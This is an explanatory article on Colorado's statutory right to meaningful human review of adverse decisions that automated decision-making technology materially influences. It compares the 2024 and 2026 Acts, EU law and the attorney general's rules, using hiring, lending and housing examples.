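# The right to human review of an adverse AI decision under US state law

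## What the right is and how it entered state law

A right to human review of an AI decision lets someone ask for a person to reconsider their case after an employer, lender, landlord or public agency has used software to help turn them down. European law has contained a version of this right for years. In the United States it is newer and comes from the states. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), called the 2026 Act below, contains that state's version and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

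Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer rents software that scores each application out of 100. A recruiter skims the ranked list, invites the top twenty applicants to interview and rejects the rest. The woman scored 41 because the software missed the page of her résumé that showed six years of payroll work.

Under the 2026 Act, the employer has thirty days to explain to the applicant, in plain language, its decision, the software's part in it, and her rights. She can then ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Review means that a trained person with the power to change the result examines the application itself. Reconsideration means that the employer makes a new decision, which may differ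 from the first. The employer may still turn her down, perhaps because the twenty people it invited have more experience. She cannot require a human to make the initial decision or stop the employer from scoring later applicants in the same way.

### The basic terms

The employer in this example is the deployer, Colorado's term for anyone doing business in the state who uses such a system to make decisions about people. The company that makes the software and rents it out is the developer. Most of the duties toward the applicant fall on the deployer. The developer's main duty is to give the deployer documentation, including instructions for human review where these apply. A company that builds a scoring tool and uses it only on its own applicants is a deployer but not a developer, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded purely internal development from the definition. The applicant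 is a "consumer", which in this statute includes employees and job seekers as well as customers.

Automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, means technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden, points out that this definition does not mention artificial intelligence. A fairly simple statistical formula can therefore qualify, as can a large language model.

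Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is "covered ADMT" when a deployer uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. A consequential decision is one about a person's access to, or terms for, education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

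An adverse outcome can be a refusal, the end of a benefit that someone already has, or a material cut in that benefit. Worse terms can also count, such as a loan offered at a rate so far above what similar borrowers pay that the applicant cannot realistically take it. A trivial difference in price does not count.

Colorado uses the term "meaningful human review" for a review in which a trained person with authority to change the decision considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output.

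### Involvement, review and audit

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that talent leaders repeatedly describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop". They mean that the tool ranks and a recruiter decides. This is human involvement in the original decision, which the recruiter provides in the payroll example. It happens before the applicant knows anything about her score, and she has no part in it.

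The legal effect of human involvement varies by state. California's rules on ADMT, which start on the same day as Colorado's statute, apply only where a business makes a decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the person involved must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If the recruiter met that test, the applicant could not claim an appeal under California's rules. In Colorado, the recruiter's presence does not by itself remove the right, because ADMT includes tools that guide or assist a human decision-maker. How the recruiter used the score may still bear on whether it materially influenced the decision.

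An older statute, the Colorado Privacy Act, makes the vocabulary even more confusing. It lets people opt out of profiling used in important decisions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a business must honor the opt-out if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but may refuse if it is "human involved" and the business supplies certain information. "Human reviewed" here describes how much attention a person paid to the output before the decision, not a review after a rejection.

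Human review on request, the subject of the 2026 Act, came later. It happens only when a person who has received an adverse outcome asks for it, and it covers that person's case alone.

Aggregate review checks how a system performs over many cases, and it can begin without a complaint. For example, Colorado's earlier statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), or 2024 Act, required each deployer to complete an impact assessment of its system at least once a year, and again within ninety days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, any performance metrics, the monitoring after launch, and any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race or disability. The deployer also had to check at least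 once a year that the system was not causing such discrimination.

If the software in the payroll example misreads every two-column résumé, a human reviewer can correct the rejection of the one applicant who asks for review but may never learn of the two hundred who didn't ask. An audit might well uncover the error, but her rejection would stand until somebody reopened it.

### Forerunners in Europe and Washington

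The best-known forerunner of the Colorado right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

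Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer that has a recruiter in the process can argue that the recruiter made the decision and the article doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that computing a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. Colorado's legislators avoided this problem by basing their test on how much the output influenced the decision, whether or not a human also took part.

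The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, set out five principles for automated systems. The fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate, and should have timely access to a person who can consider and remedy problems if the system fails or makes an error, or if they want to contest its effects on them. The Blueprint added that the human process should be accessible and effective, and that the people who run it should have suitable training. It was not binding, so a rejected applicant could not rely on it against an employer.

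The 2024 Act cites neither Article 22 nor the Blueprint, so its text alone does not prove that Colorado's drafters borrowed from them. But the appeal it created closely resembles the human intervention in Article 22 and the human consideration in the Blueprint, and the Act required private businesses to offer it.

### The appeal in the 2024 Act

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive statute on AI. The House passed it 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. The statute mainly addressed algorithmic discrimination, and its central requirement was that deployers use reasonable care to protect people from it.

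Under the Colorado law, the right to human review applied when a "high-risk" AI system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision that went against a person. The deployer then had to provide "an opportunity to appeal an adverse consequential decision", and the appeal "must, if technically feasible, allow for human review". The deployer could withhold the appeal where offering it was "not in the best interest of the consumer", which included any case where delay "might pose a risk to the life or safety" of the person.

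If human review was not technically feasible, a deployer would still have owed the applicant some other kind of appeal. The exception for the consumer's interest or safety removed the appeal altogether. That exception is much easier to imagine in health care, where an appeal might delay urgent treatment, than in hiring. It is harder still to think of a job application that a person could not technically reread. On paper, most rejected applicants would therefore have had a firm claim to a human reviewer.

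The legislators left "human review" undefined. They did not require any training for the reviewer, or specify what the reviewer had to look at or how much weight the system's output could carry in the review. An employer could have argued that quickly confirming the score was enough.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could, under certain conditions, skip the risk management program, the impact assessments and the public statement about its systems, but it was not exempt from providing the appeal. For larger deployers, the appeal was one of a longer set of requirements, and a deployer that met them all could claim a presumption that it had used reasonable care.

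### Repeal and replacement

When Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and he soon formed a working group to propose revisions. Attempts to amend the statute failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. In the special session, legislators did postpone the start of deployers' duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, the date given in Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

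By the spring of 2026, industry and the Trump administration opposed the statute, and the AI company xAI had challenged it in federal court. A bill to replace it was introduced on 1 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, nearly seven weeks before the old duties were due to begin. Zweifel-Keegan therefore calls the 2024 Act "never implemented".

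Colorado's 2026 Act keeps the review of single cases but no longer requires aggregate review. It has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers no longer have to run risk management programs, carry out impact assessments or report discrimination to the attorney general. Davis Polk, a law firm, counts the duty of care, the programs and the assessments among the most controversial elements of the old statute. EPIC regards what was lost as important safety and testing requirements, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the risk management and governance obligations burdensome.

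Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as an addition of 2026 that the earlier statute lacked. That is a mistake, as the appeal clause of the 2024 Act shows. The legislators kept the right and rewrote it, and the new wording differs from the old in ways that pull in opposite directions:

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can get | An appeal, with human review | Meaningful human review and reconsideration |
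| Standard for the review | None in the text | A statutory definition, including training, authority and primary evidence |
| General limit | Technical feasibility | Commercial reasonableness |
| Exception for the person's own interest or safety | Yes | No |

The definition helps the payroll applicant. If the employer's reviewer merely confirms her score of 41, she has not received meaningful human review, because the reviewer has defaulted to the output. The change in the limit from what is technically possible to what is commercially reasonable probably hurts her. Rereading one application is nearly always technically possible, but an employer with tens of thousands of applicants can at least argue that rereading applications on request is not commercially reasonable.

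In 2024, the right to human review was a fallback for when a set of duties failed to prevent a bad decision. The 2026 Act instead provides it alongside notice and the correction of personal data. The deployer must give notice without being asked, but the individual must request correction or review after a decision has gone wrong.

The Colorado General Assembly left much of the detail to the state's attorney general, who had until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on notice, correction and human review. The attorney general's office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and invited written comments into late October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to Staney. As of early December 2026, nobody in Colorado has been able to use the right, because it covers only decisions that deployers make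 from 1 January 2027.

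## Which decisions give rise to the right in Colorado

A deployer owes an applicant human review only if the tool counts as ADMT, the decision is consequential, the tool's output materially influenced the decision, and the outcome is adverse. The deployer itself judges whether these conditions are met. If it concludes that one is not, it need not send the notice that tells the applicant about the right to review, and the applicant may never learn of it.

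### Tools inside and outside the definition

The definition of ADMT does not depend on AI. *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, a bulletin from Littler, a law firm for employers, notes that the definition therefore covers many computational tools that employers were using long before the current wave of AI.

The Colorado General Assembly then excluded a list of ordinary technologies, including firewalls, databases, web hosting, spam filters, spell-checkers and calculators. Few people would have thought that these make decisions about anyone. The exclusions for spreadsheets, summaries and chatbots are harder to apply.

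A spreadsheet is outside the definition of ADMT only if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning or a large AI model. A landlord who types each applicant's income and the rent into a spreadsheet, reads the ratio and decides for herself is not using ADMT. If she adds a column in which a language model grades each applicant's cover letter, the spreadsheet is no longer excluded. It is probably also not excluded if a formula marks applicants "reject" and nobody analyzes the result.

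The exclusion for summaries covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A recruiter can therefore have software summarize each résumé in a paragraph, but software that also adds "strong fit" is doing more than summarizing. A matching exclusion in the definition of consequential decision supports this reading, because it applies only where the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

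This exclusion could leave someone with a real grievance and no remedy. Suppose the software in the payroll example had only summarized the woman's résumé, leaving out the page with her six years of payroll work, and the recruiter had rejected her because the summary showed no experience. The software would have made the same mistake as when it scored her 41, and she would have lost the same interview. But she would have no right to review unless she could persuade the attorney general that choosing what to put in the summary was an inference about her.

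The definition excludes a chatbot that gives consumers information if no one contracted, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if it operates under an acceptable use policy that forbids such use. A bank's help assistant can meet both conditions. A manager who pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whom to interview intends to use it in a consequential decision, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, even if the vendor's policy forbids that use.

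### Decisions inside and outside the definition

A consequential decision must fall within one of seven "covered domains," some of which are narrower than their names suggest. Employment means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so the statute does not cover a company's use of software to choose among freelance designers, as Littler also concludes. Housing means the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, so a shopkeeper who cannot get a commercial lease has no claim.

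Littler also reads the statute as excluding applicants and employees who live in other states, but that is less certain. The definition of "consumer" mentions job applicants who are Colorado residents, but it also includes any individual whose opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a business there in a consequential decision. A Kansas resident who applies for a job in Denver could argue that this language covers them.

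The statute may cover a wide range of financial decisions. The General Assembly wrote only "a financial or lending service". The August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, from the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, listed these services as credit and loans, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing and installment plans. In one of the draft's examples, a bank used software to decide which overdue credit card debts to send to collections, and the department treated that as a consequential decision. The department later revised the draft, but the example shows that its staff thought the statute reached well beyond loan approvals.

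The General Assembly also listed decisions and activities that are not consequential, some of them conditionally. Routine scheduling, customer service triage and administrative routing are excluded only if they do not materially influence whether someone gets an opportunity or service, or at what price. For example, a clinic can let software pick appointment times, but it loses the exclusion if it refuses appointments to patients who the software predicts will not turn up.

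Colorado's right to human review unconditionally excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. A woman who never sees a job advertisement because an ad system did not select her therefore cannot request a review. The General Assembly also excluded activities related to technologies for cybersecurity, sanctions compliance and money laundering controls, but facial recognition used for sanctions compliance is still covered unless its sole purpose is to confirm a person's identity.

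The exclusion for fraud prevention may matter most to ordinary applicants. Suppose a bank refuses a man a checking account because its fraud model mistakes his application for identity theft. He has lost a financial service because of a computed output, and a person could probably clear up the mistake in ten minutes by looking at his documents. But activities relating to fraud prevention technology are not consequential decisions, so he has no right to human review. He might argue that the exclusion's final words, "required under state or federal law", qualify everything before them, in which case a fraud score that the bank adopted by choice would not be excluded. However, those words may well qualify only the "reporting controls" next to them.

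### What "materially influence" means

Zweifel-Keegan calls material influence the limiting factor in Colorado, because so many tools pass the earlier tests. The General Assembly set two requirements, and an output must meet both:

- Someone uses the output in making the decision, and it is a "non-de minimis factor" there. *De minimis* is lawyers' Latin for too small to matter.
- The output affects the outcome of the decision, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

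Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. If software merely fills in the date on a rejection letter, it has influenced nothing.

The phrase "affects the outcome" can be read in two ways. It sounds like a test of causation, under which a score has no effect if the recruiter would have made the same decision without it. But the words that follow describe ways of taking part in a decision, and on their natural meaning, a tool that ranks candidates affects the outcome by ranking them. The causal test is also very hard to apply, because the applicant cannot know what the recruiter would have done without the score, and often the recruiter can't either.

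The attorney general's rules deal with this by specifying who has to produce the evidence. The Colorado Department of Law was undecided at first. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened the matter to comment in August, and Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm, reported that the department was still seeking input on the standard. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog about data privacy, the two candidate standards both presumed material influence unless the deployer rebutted it, and they differed mainly in how hard the rebuttal would be. Byte Back thought that companies would find Standard No. 2 easier to satisfy, given their current practices.

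The department chose Standard No. 2 for its interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation. Business had therefore obtained the milder of the two versions before the argument over the final text began.

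### The presumption in the adopted rules

Under Rule 6.2 of the adopted rules, which Staney quotes, the state presumes that an output mattered to a decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. For example, if a recruiter saw an applicant's score before deciding, the state presumes that the score mattered.

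The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output, had the reasonably necessary time and the authority to do so, and knew enough about the subject. It can also point to a decision that was inconsistent with the output. For example, if a manager hired the candidate ranked seventh, the employer has some evidence that the ranking did not determine whom the manager hired.

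That last kind of evidence needs care, because one departure from the ranking in two hundred hires shows very little about the other 199. A manager who never departs from it may be deferring to the software, or may have looked hard at every candidate and agreed. The record of decisions alone cannot show which, so the evidence about time and independent analysis probably has to count most. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) had already warned employers in August to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered. Staney quotes the firm's reading of the adopted text, that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

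### The hiring manager who saw the scores

Rule 6.3 of the adopted rules gives an example from hiring. A manager interviews the candidates, reviews samples of their work and sees the score the software gave each of them. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while making the decision. But the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, such as interview notes and written comments on the work samples.

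Staney then changes the facts so that the manager reads only the software's ranked list and hires whoever is first. This manager has no other information to analyze, spends no time on analysis and follows the output exactly, so the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

A candidate who scored 78 might lose a job to someone who scored 91. If the manager simply took the top name, the software materially influenced the rejection, so the candidate is entitled to an explanation and can ask for human review. If the manager interviewed everyone and wrote down that this candidate could not explain how to reconcile two accounts, the employer can rebut the presumption. The software then does not count as covered ADMT for that decision, and the candidate has no right to human review.

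There is a decent case for this result. A person with authority has already looked at the evidence for the candidate who met the manager, which is what the other candidate is asking for. Requiring the employer to repeat that review would cost money and might change few decisions.

But the manager's interview is not equivalent to a review under the 2026 Act, which requires a reviewer to have training and enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations and the main factors behind it. The hiring manager in the example may know none of this. If the manager saw a score of 78 before the interview and took it as a fair measure, the interview may have been less independent than it appears from the notes. The employer also makes the first decision about whether its own notes are good enough. If it decides that they are, it sends no notice, and the candidate has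 no occasion to disagree. Deployers must keep records for three years to demonstrate compliance, so the attorney general could later ask to see the evidence, but someone would first have to give the office a reason to ask.

The example also covers only candidates who reached the manager. In the payroll case, the recruiter used the ranking to pick twenty people for interview. However carefully a manager then interviews those twenty, the interview notes contain nothing about the woman who scored 41. The recruiter had already rejected her after looking at hardly anything besides the list. The Colorado Department of Law took a similar approach in its August draft, in which an employer used software to select 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and owed notices to the other 77. An employer should therefore assess each rejection at the stage where it happened.

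If the software rejects people automatically and no one looks at the output, the attorney general hardly needs a presumption, because the output is the decision. If an employer instead hid the scores from the manager until after the choice, the presumption that Staney quotes would not apply, as long as the software had not already filtered or sorted the candidates.

### How the EU court treated a credit score

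The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

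The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. This met the Court of Justice's test, which treats a score as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender generally did not know.

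Colorado's threshold is lower than the one in SCHUFA. A lender might give a bureau's score a quarter of the weight in its decision and base the rest on income, employment and savings. It could plausibly deny that it draws strongly on the score, but it would struggle to call a quarter of the decision minimal. Colorado also applies a presumption against deployers, whereas the ruling in SCHUFA rested on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how lenders behave.

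The Court of Justice made the bureau answerable for the score as a decision, whereas in Colorado the request for review goes to the lender that used the score, and the bureau is at most a developer. Colorado's approach is probably more useful to a person who wants the loan, because the lender, unlike the bureau, can reverse the refusal. The bureau is the better target if the person wants to know why the score was low.

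### The argument over the threshold

Business groups wanted a higher threshold from the start. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wrote in July that "non-de minimis" was significantly lower than the test in California, where the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It warned that broad wording could discourage innovation, disrupt routine operations and leave companies with different duties in different states. The two tests do differ, but the General Assembly wrote "non-de minimis" into the statute, and an attorney general implementing a statute cannot replace its threshold with another state's. Rules could clarify the test, and CCIA asked for clear presumptions, but matching California would take an amendment.

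In October, Crenshaw made the more precise objection that the interim draft confused correlation with causation. The draft applied the presumption when an output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds still triggers the presumption, so the rule penalizes accuracy and weakens the incentive to have a human review anything.

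Agreement between a tool and a recruiter is by itself weak evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter, and it gets weaker as tools improve. If each is right 90% of the time about whether an applicant is qualified, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases even if the recruiter never looks at the tool's output. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree in about 90% of cases.

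The adopted rules, as Staney describes them, focus on whether the decision-maker saw the output, and a decision inconsistent with the output is one way to rebut the presumption. This does not fully answer Crenshaw, since seeing a score is no better proof of influence than agreeing with it, and the statute requires an effect on the outcome. The better defense of the presumption is practical. The employer knows what its manager read and for how long, and can easily record it. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking. Employers also have a fairly strong reason to have their managers do a real review and record it, because doing so can free them from the review duty altogether.

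Crenshaw also asked the department to declare that tools applying fixed human criteria are not covered ADMT, because they exercise no discretion. One example is software that refuses everyone whose income is above a program's limit. The October draft accepted a consistently applied hard cut-off only as a ground for rebuttal. The request has some merit, since a person wrote the rule and the software only applies it. But the software can still get the facts wrong. If it counts a one-time insurance payout as regular income, it will refuse an applicant who qualifies for help, and a human reviewer could easily find that error.

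Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called them a positive step in comments filed on 26 October, the day of the public hearing. But EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The rebuttal is one provision they could use this way. An employer can train managers to write three lines of notes after every interview, and the notes will look much the same whether the manager weighed the evidence or had already settled on the top score. How well the presumption works will depend on how closely the attorney general reads those notes.

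### Adverse outcomes, including price and terms

Even when software has materially influenced a consequential decision, the right arises only if the outcome was adverse. Refusals and cuts in an existing benefit are clear cases, but getting only part of what one asked for can also count. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's August examples, a student applied for a scholarship worth up to full tuition with room and board, and the software set the award at half of tuition, or $16,850 in the first year. The department treated that as an adverse outcome. It did the same when an automated system did not recommend a software developer for promotion.

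The General Assembly added two conditions for decisions about price and terms. The terms must be materially worse than those the deployer offers to "similarly situated consumers". They must also be reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access to the opportunity or service, or otherwise fundamentally alter it.

In another August example, a landlord relied entirely on software to set a tenant's security deposit at $2,500 for a three-bedroom apartment. Other tenants had paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for units of the same size, and the software chose the higher figure because the tenant had no recent rental history. The department said that the landlord owed the tenant an adverse outcome notice, but its example did not address whether the deposit affected the tenant's access to housing. An extra $1,000 before moving in can easily prevent someone from renting an apartment,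 though a tenant with ample savings would pay it.

The comparison with similar people could cause more trouble. The landlord might reply that everyone without a recent rental history pays $2,500, so this tenant got the same terms as similar tenants. If the attorney general accepted that, deployers could defeat most claims about price by using the factor that raised the price to define the comparison group. The August example suggests a broader comparison, since it compared the tenant with everyone who rented a unit of that size. Only the landlord knows what those other tenants paid, so a tenant who receives no notice usually cannot find out that the terms were worse.

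## How a person learns of the decision and asks for review

Suppose the payroll employer in Denver accepts that its scoring software is covered ADMT. The applicant submits her résumé in mid-December 2026. The recruiter goes through the ranked list and rejects her on 4 January 2027. The 2026 Act protects her even though she applied before it took effect, because the date of the decision determines whether the Act applies.

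### The notice before the decision

Before it rejects anyone, the employer must give applicants a clear and conspicuous notice that it has used or will use covered ADMT in a decision about them, with instructions for getting more information. Colorado law also allows the employer to post a prominent public notice at the point where people deal with the business instead of writing to each applicant, so a sentence and a link next to the "Submit application" button would probably be enough.

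The notice can be the same for every applicant and need not offer a way to opt out of the scoring. Many people will scroll past it, but it could matter later, because an employer that decides its software did not materially influence a rejection will send nothing afterwards. An applicant who saw the notice at least knows that software was in use and can ask about it. An employer that announced covered ADMT on its careers page would also need to explain why it then treated every rejection as not materially influenced by the software.

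### From rejection to answer

After rejecting the applicant, the employer has 30 days to send her an adverse outcome disclosure, which explains the decision and her rights. The 30 days start on the date of the decision, even if she hears of it later. According to Staney, the adopted rules also give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to finish the review.

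If the employer takes all the time it has, and the applicant waits for each reply before her next step, her calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4 January | The recruiter rejects her | |
| Wednesday, 3 February | The employer sends the disclosure | 30 days from the decision |
| Thursday, 4 February | She asks for more information | None in the Act |
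| Friday, 19 February | The employer answers | 15 days |
| Monday, 22 February | She asks for human review | None in the Act |
| Thursday, 4 March | The employer confirms her request | 10 days |
| Thursday, 8 April | The employer finishes the review | 45 days |

She waits 94 days in all. She could save 18 of them by asking for information and review together on 4 February, which would move the last date to 21 March. But she would then be asking for review before she knew what data the software had used.

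In the calendar, each of the last three limits runs from the day the employer receives her request. Staney does not say when they start, but receipt is the natural choice, and the Colorado Department of Law used it in its August draft for information requests sent by mail or email. If the 45 days ran from the employer's confirmation instead, the review could last until 18 April. Staney also describes the rules as adopted but not yet final in early December, so these three limits depend on the rules taking effect with the statute on 1 January.

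The Act sets no deadline for the applicant, and the deadlines Staney lists all apply to the employer. If she waits, she could still lose her chance at the job, since the employer will probably have hired someone by the spring. She could eventually lose the evidence too, because the employer must keep records of the decision for only three years, until 4 January 2030.

To limit the harm from delay, the August draft required deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A family whose energy subsidy an agency is about to cut could then keep receiving payments until a person had looked at the case. The department also wanted the disclosure to give the date on which such a cut takes effect. A suspension would help the payroll applicant less, unless the employer was willing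 to leave the post empty until April. Staney's account of the adopted rules does not mention a suspension.

### What the disclosure must contain

The disclosure must describe the decision and the software's part in it, explain the applicant's rights, and give her a simple process for requesting more information about the system and its inputs. The General Assembly did not mention reasons for the decision. An employer could read the statute narrowly and write only that it had decided not to interview her and that software had ranked the candidates, without explaining why she ranked low.

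In August the department proposed to close that gap by requiring deployers to state the principal reasons "with specificity". Citing their internal standards or policies would not have been enough. If the outcome was based on a score or an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status from their job history and address, the deployer would have had to disclose the score or inference and the personal data behind it. The deployer would also have had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580.

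The draft called for equal detail about the system's role. In one example, an employer told an unsuccessful candidate that it had weighted an automated score the same as its interviewers' scores. That is much more useful than "we use technology to assist our hiring team," because the candidate can tell how much a faulty score could have affected the decision.

Under the August draft, the payroll employer would therefore have had to tell the applicant about her score of 41. A good disclosure would add that the recruiter invited the twenty highest scorers and that her score was low mainly because the software found no payroll experience in her résumé, so she would see the mistake at once.

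Some employers could not write that letter because they do not know why their software produces its scores. Under the department's proposal, a deployer that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision would be in breach. This strict position has support in the statute. The General Assembly excused deployers from passing on technical details that the developer never gave them, but the excuse covers only the additional information, not the description of the system's role. If the rule stands, employers would be wise to ask vendors for explanations before signing a contract.

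Under the draft, a deployer counted as having notified someone once it sent the disclosure to the person's last known email or postal address. A deployer that had two channels had to use both. A tenant who has just lost an apartment may soon leave the old address, and might then learn of the right only through the second channel.

### More information and trade secrets

A person who asks for more information can get the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. The August draft required the deployer to identify each source by name. If a data broker had supplied an old address, for instance, the deployer would have had to name the broker and the broker's own source for it.

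The department originally wanted this information to be available immediately to anyone who clicked a link or called a toll-free number, and within ten business days to anyone who wrote. The adopted rules allow 15 days, which is about the same as ten business days. If that limit also covers online requests, deployers now have about two weeks to provide information that the department first thought they could post on a web page.

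The payroll applicant might get an answer containing only a product name, a vendor and the words "employment history, education; source: your résumé". She could rule out a mix-up with somebody else's background report, but she would not know that the software had missed a page.

Deployers need not disclose trade secrets or information that state or federal law protects. A lender could probably withhold a credit model's formula and the weight of each factor. It would have a much weaker case for withholding an applicant's income figure, because that is the applicant's own information. Its case for withholding the applicant's score is weaker than for the formula but stronger than for the income figure. A vendor may argue that its scores reveal how its product works, but one person's score reveals very little about that.

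A deployer that withholds information from a person must tell them so. The August draft set stricter requirements for developers that withheld information from deployers. They had to give their legal authority, and if the information was a trade secret, they had to satisfy the disclosure requirement in another way that kept it secret. The department did not propose the same requirements for deployers dealing with the public. A rejected applicant might therefore receive one line saying that the employer has withheld trade secrets, with no way to judge whether that is true.

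Nobody has to give an explanation to the extent that it would compromise a legally required program against fraud, money laundering or the financing of terrorism. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse to tell an applicant which pattern of transfers it flags as suspicious, since a money launderer could use that information to avoid detection.

### Correcting the data

The applicant can also ask how to obtain the personal data the employer used and correct anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. The General Assembly tied this to the correction right in the Colorado Privacy Act. That act normally excludes job applicants, but the General Assembly lifted the exclusion for corrections under the 2026 Act because the right would otherwise have been useless to the people in most of the hiring examples.

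If she obtains her file and it wrongly lists "payroll experience: 0 years", she can have that fact corrected. The right does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she cannot have her score of 41 changed on this basis. The General Assembly did not define "protected evaluations".

The limit is sensible because an employer can check a fact, such as the number of years someone has worked, against a résumé or a pay slip. A score of 41 is what the software computed from its inputs, and a forecast that someone will leave within a year cannot be false on the day the software makes it. If people could "correct" scores, every rejected applicant could ask for a higher one, and the employer would have no document to check the request against.

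But the distinction is less clear in practice. An employer might refuse to change "payroll experience: 0 years" on the grounds that it is the software's classification. That argument should fail, because the field records a fact about the person's work history, regardless of how the employer obtained it. "Relevant experience: low" is harder to categorize because it combines a fact with a judgment about relevance.

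The Act does not require an employer that corrects an error in an applicant's record to run the software again or reconsider the rejection. To have the rejection reconsidered, the applicant also has to ask for human review, where she can use the corrected record as evidence that the score was based on incorrect information. The August draft made this link between correction and review explicit for people turned down because of missing information. The deployer had to tell them what was missing, such as five years of employment history, but did not have to accept it until they asked for meaningful human review.

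Someone whose file is accurate has nothing to correct and can only ask for review. For example, software might predict that a man will soon quit because his record correctly shows four jobs in five years. He can argue that the prediction is unreliable in his case because two of the employers went bankrupt, but he needs a person to hear that argument.

### Notices that federal law already requires

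Lenders have long sent similar letters under federal law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that turns someone down because of a report from a credit bureau or a background-check company must tell the person so and name the company that supplied the report. Lawyers call both letters adverse-action notices.

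Under Colorado law, a lender that sends the federal notice need not send a second one if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender can add to its usual letter that it used covered ADMT and explain how the applicant can learn more and ask for correction or review.

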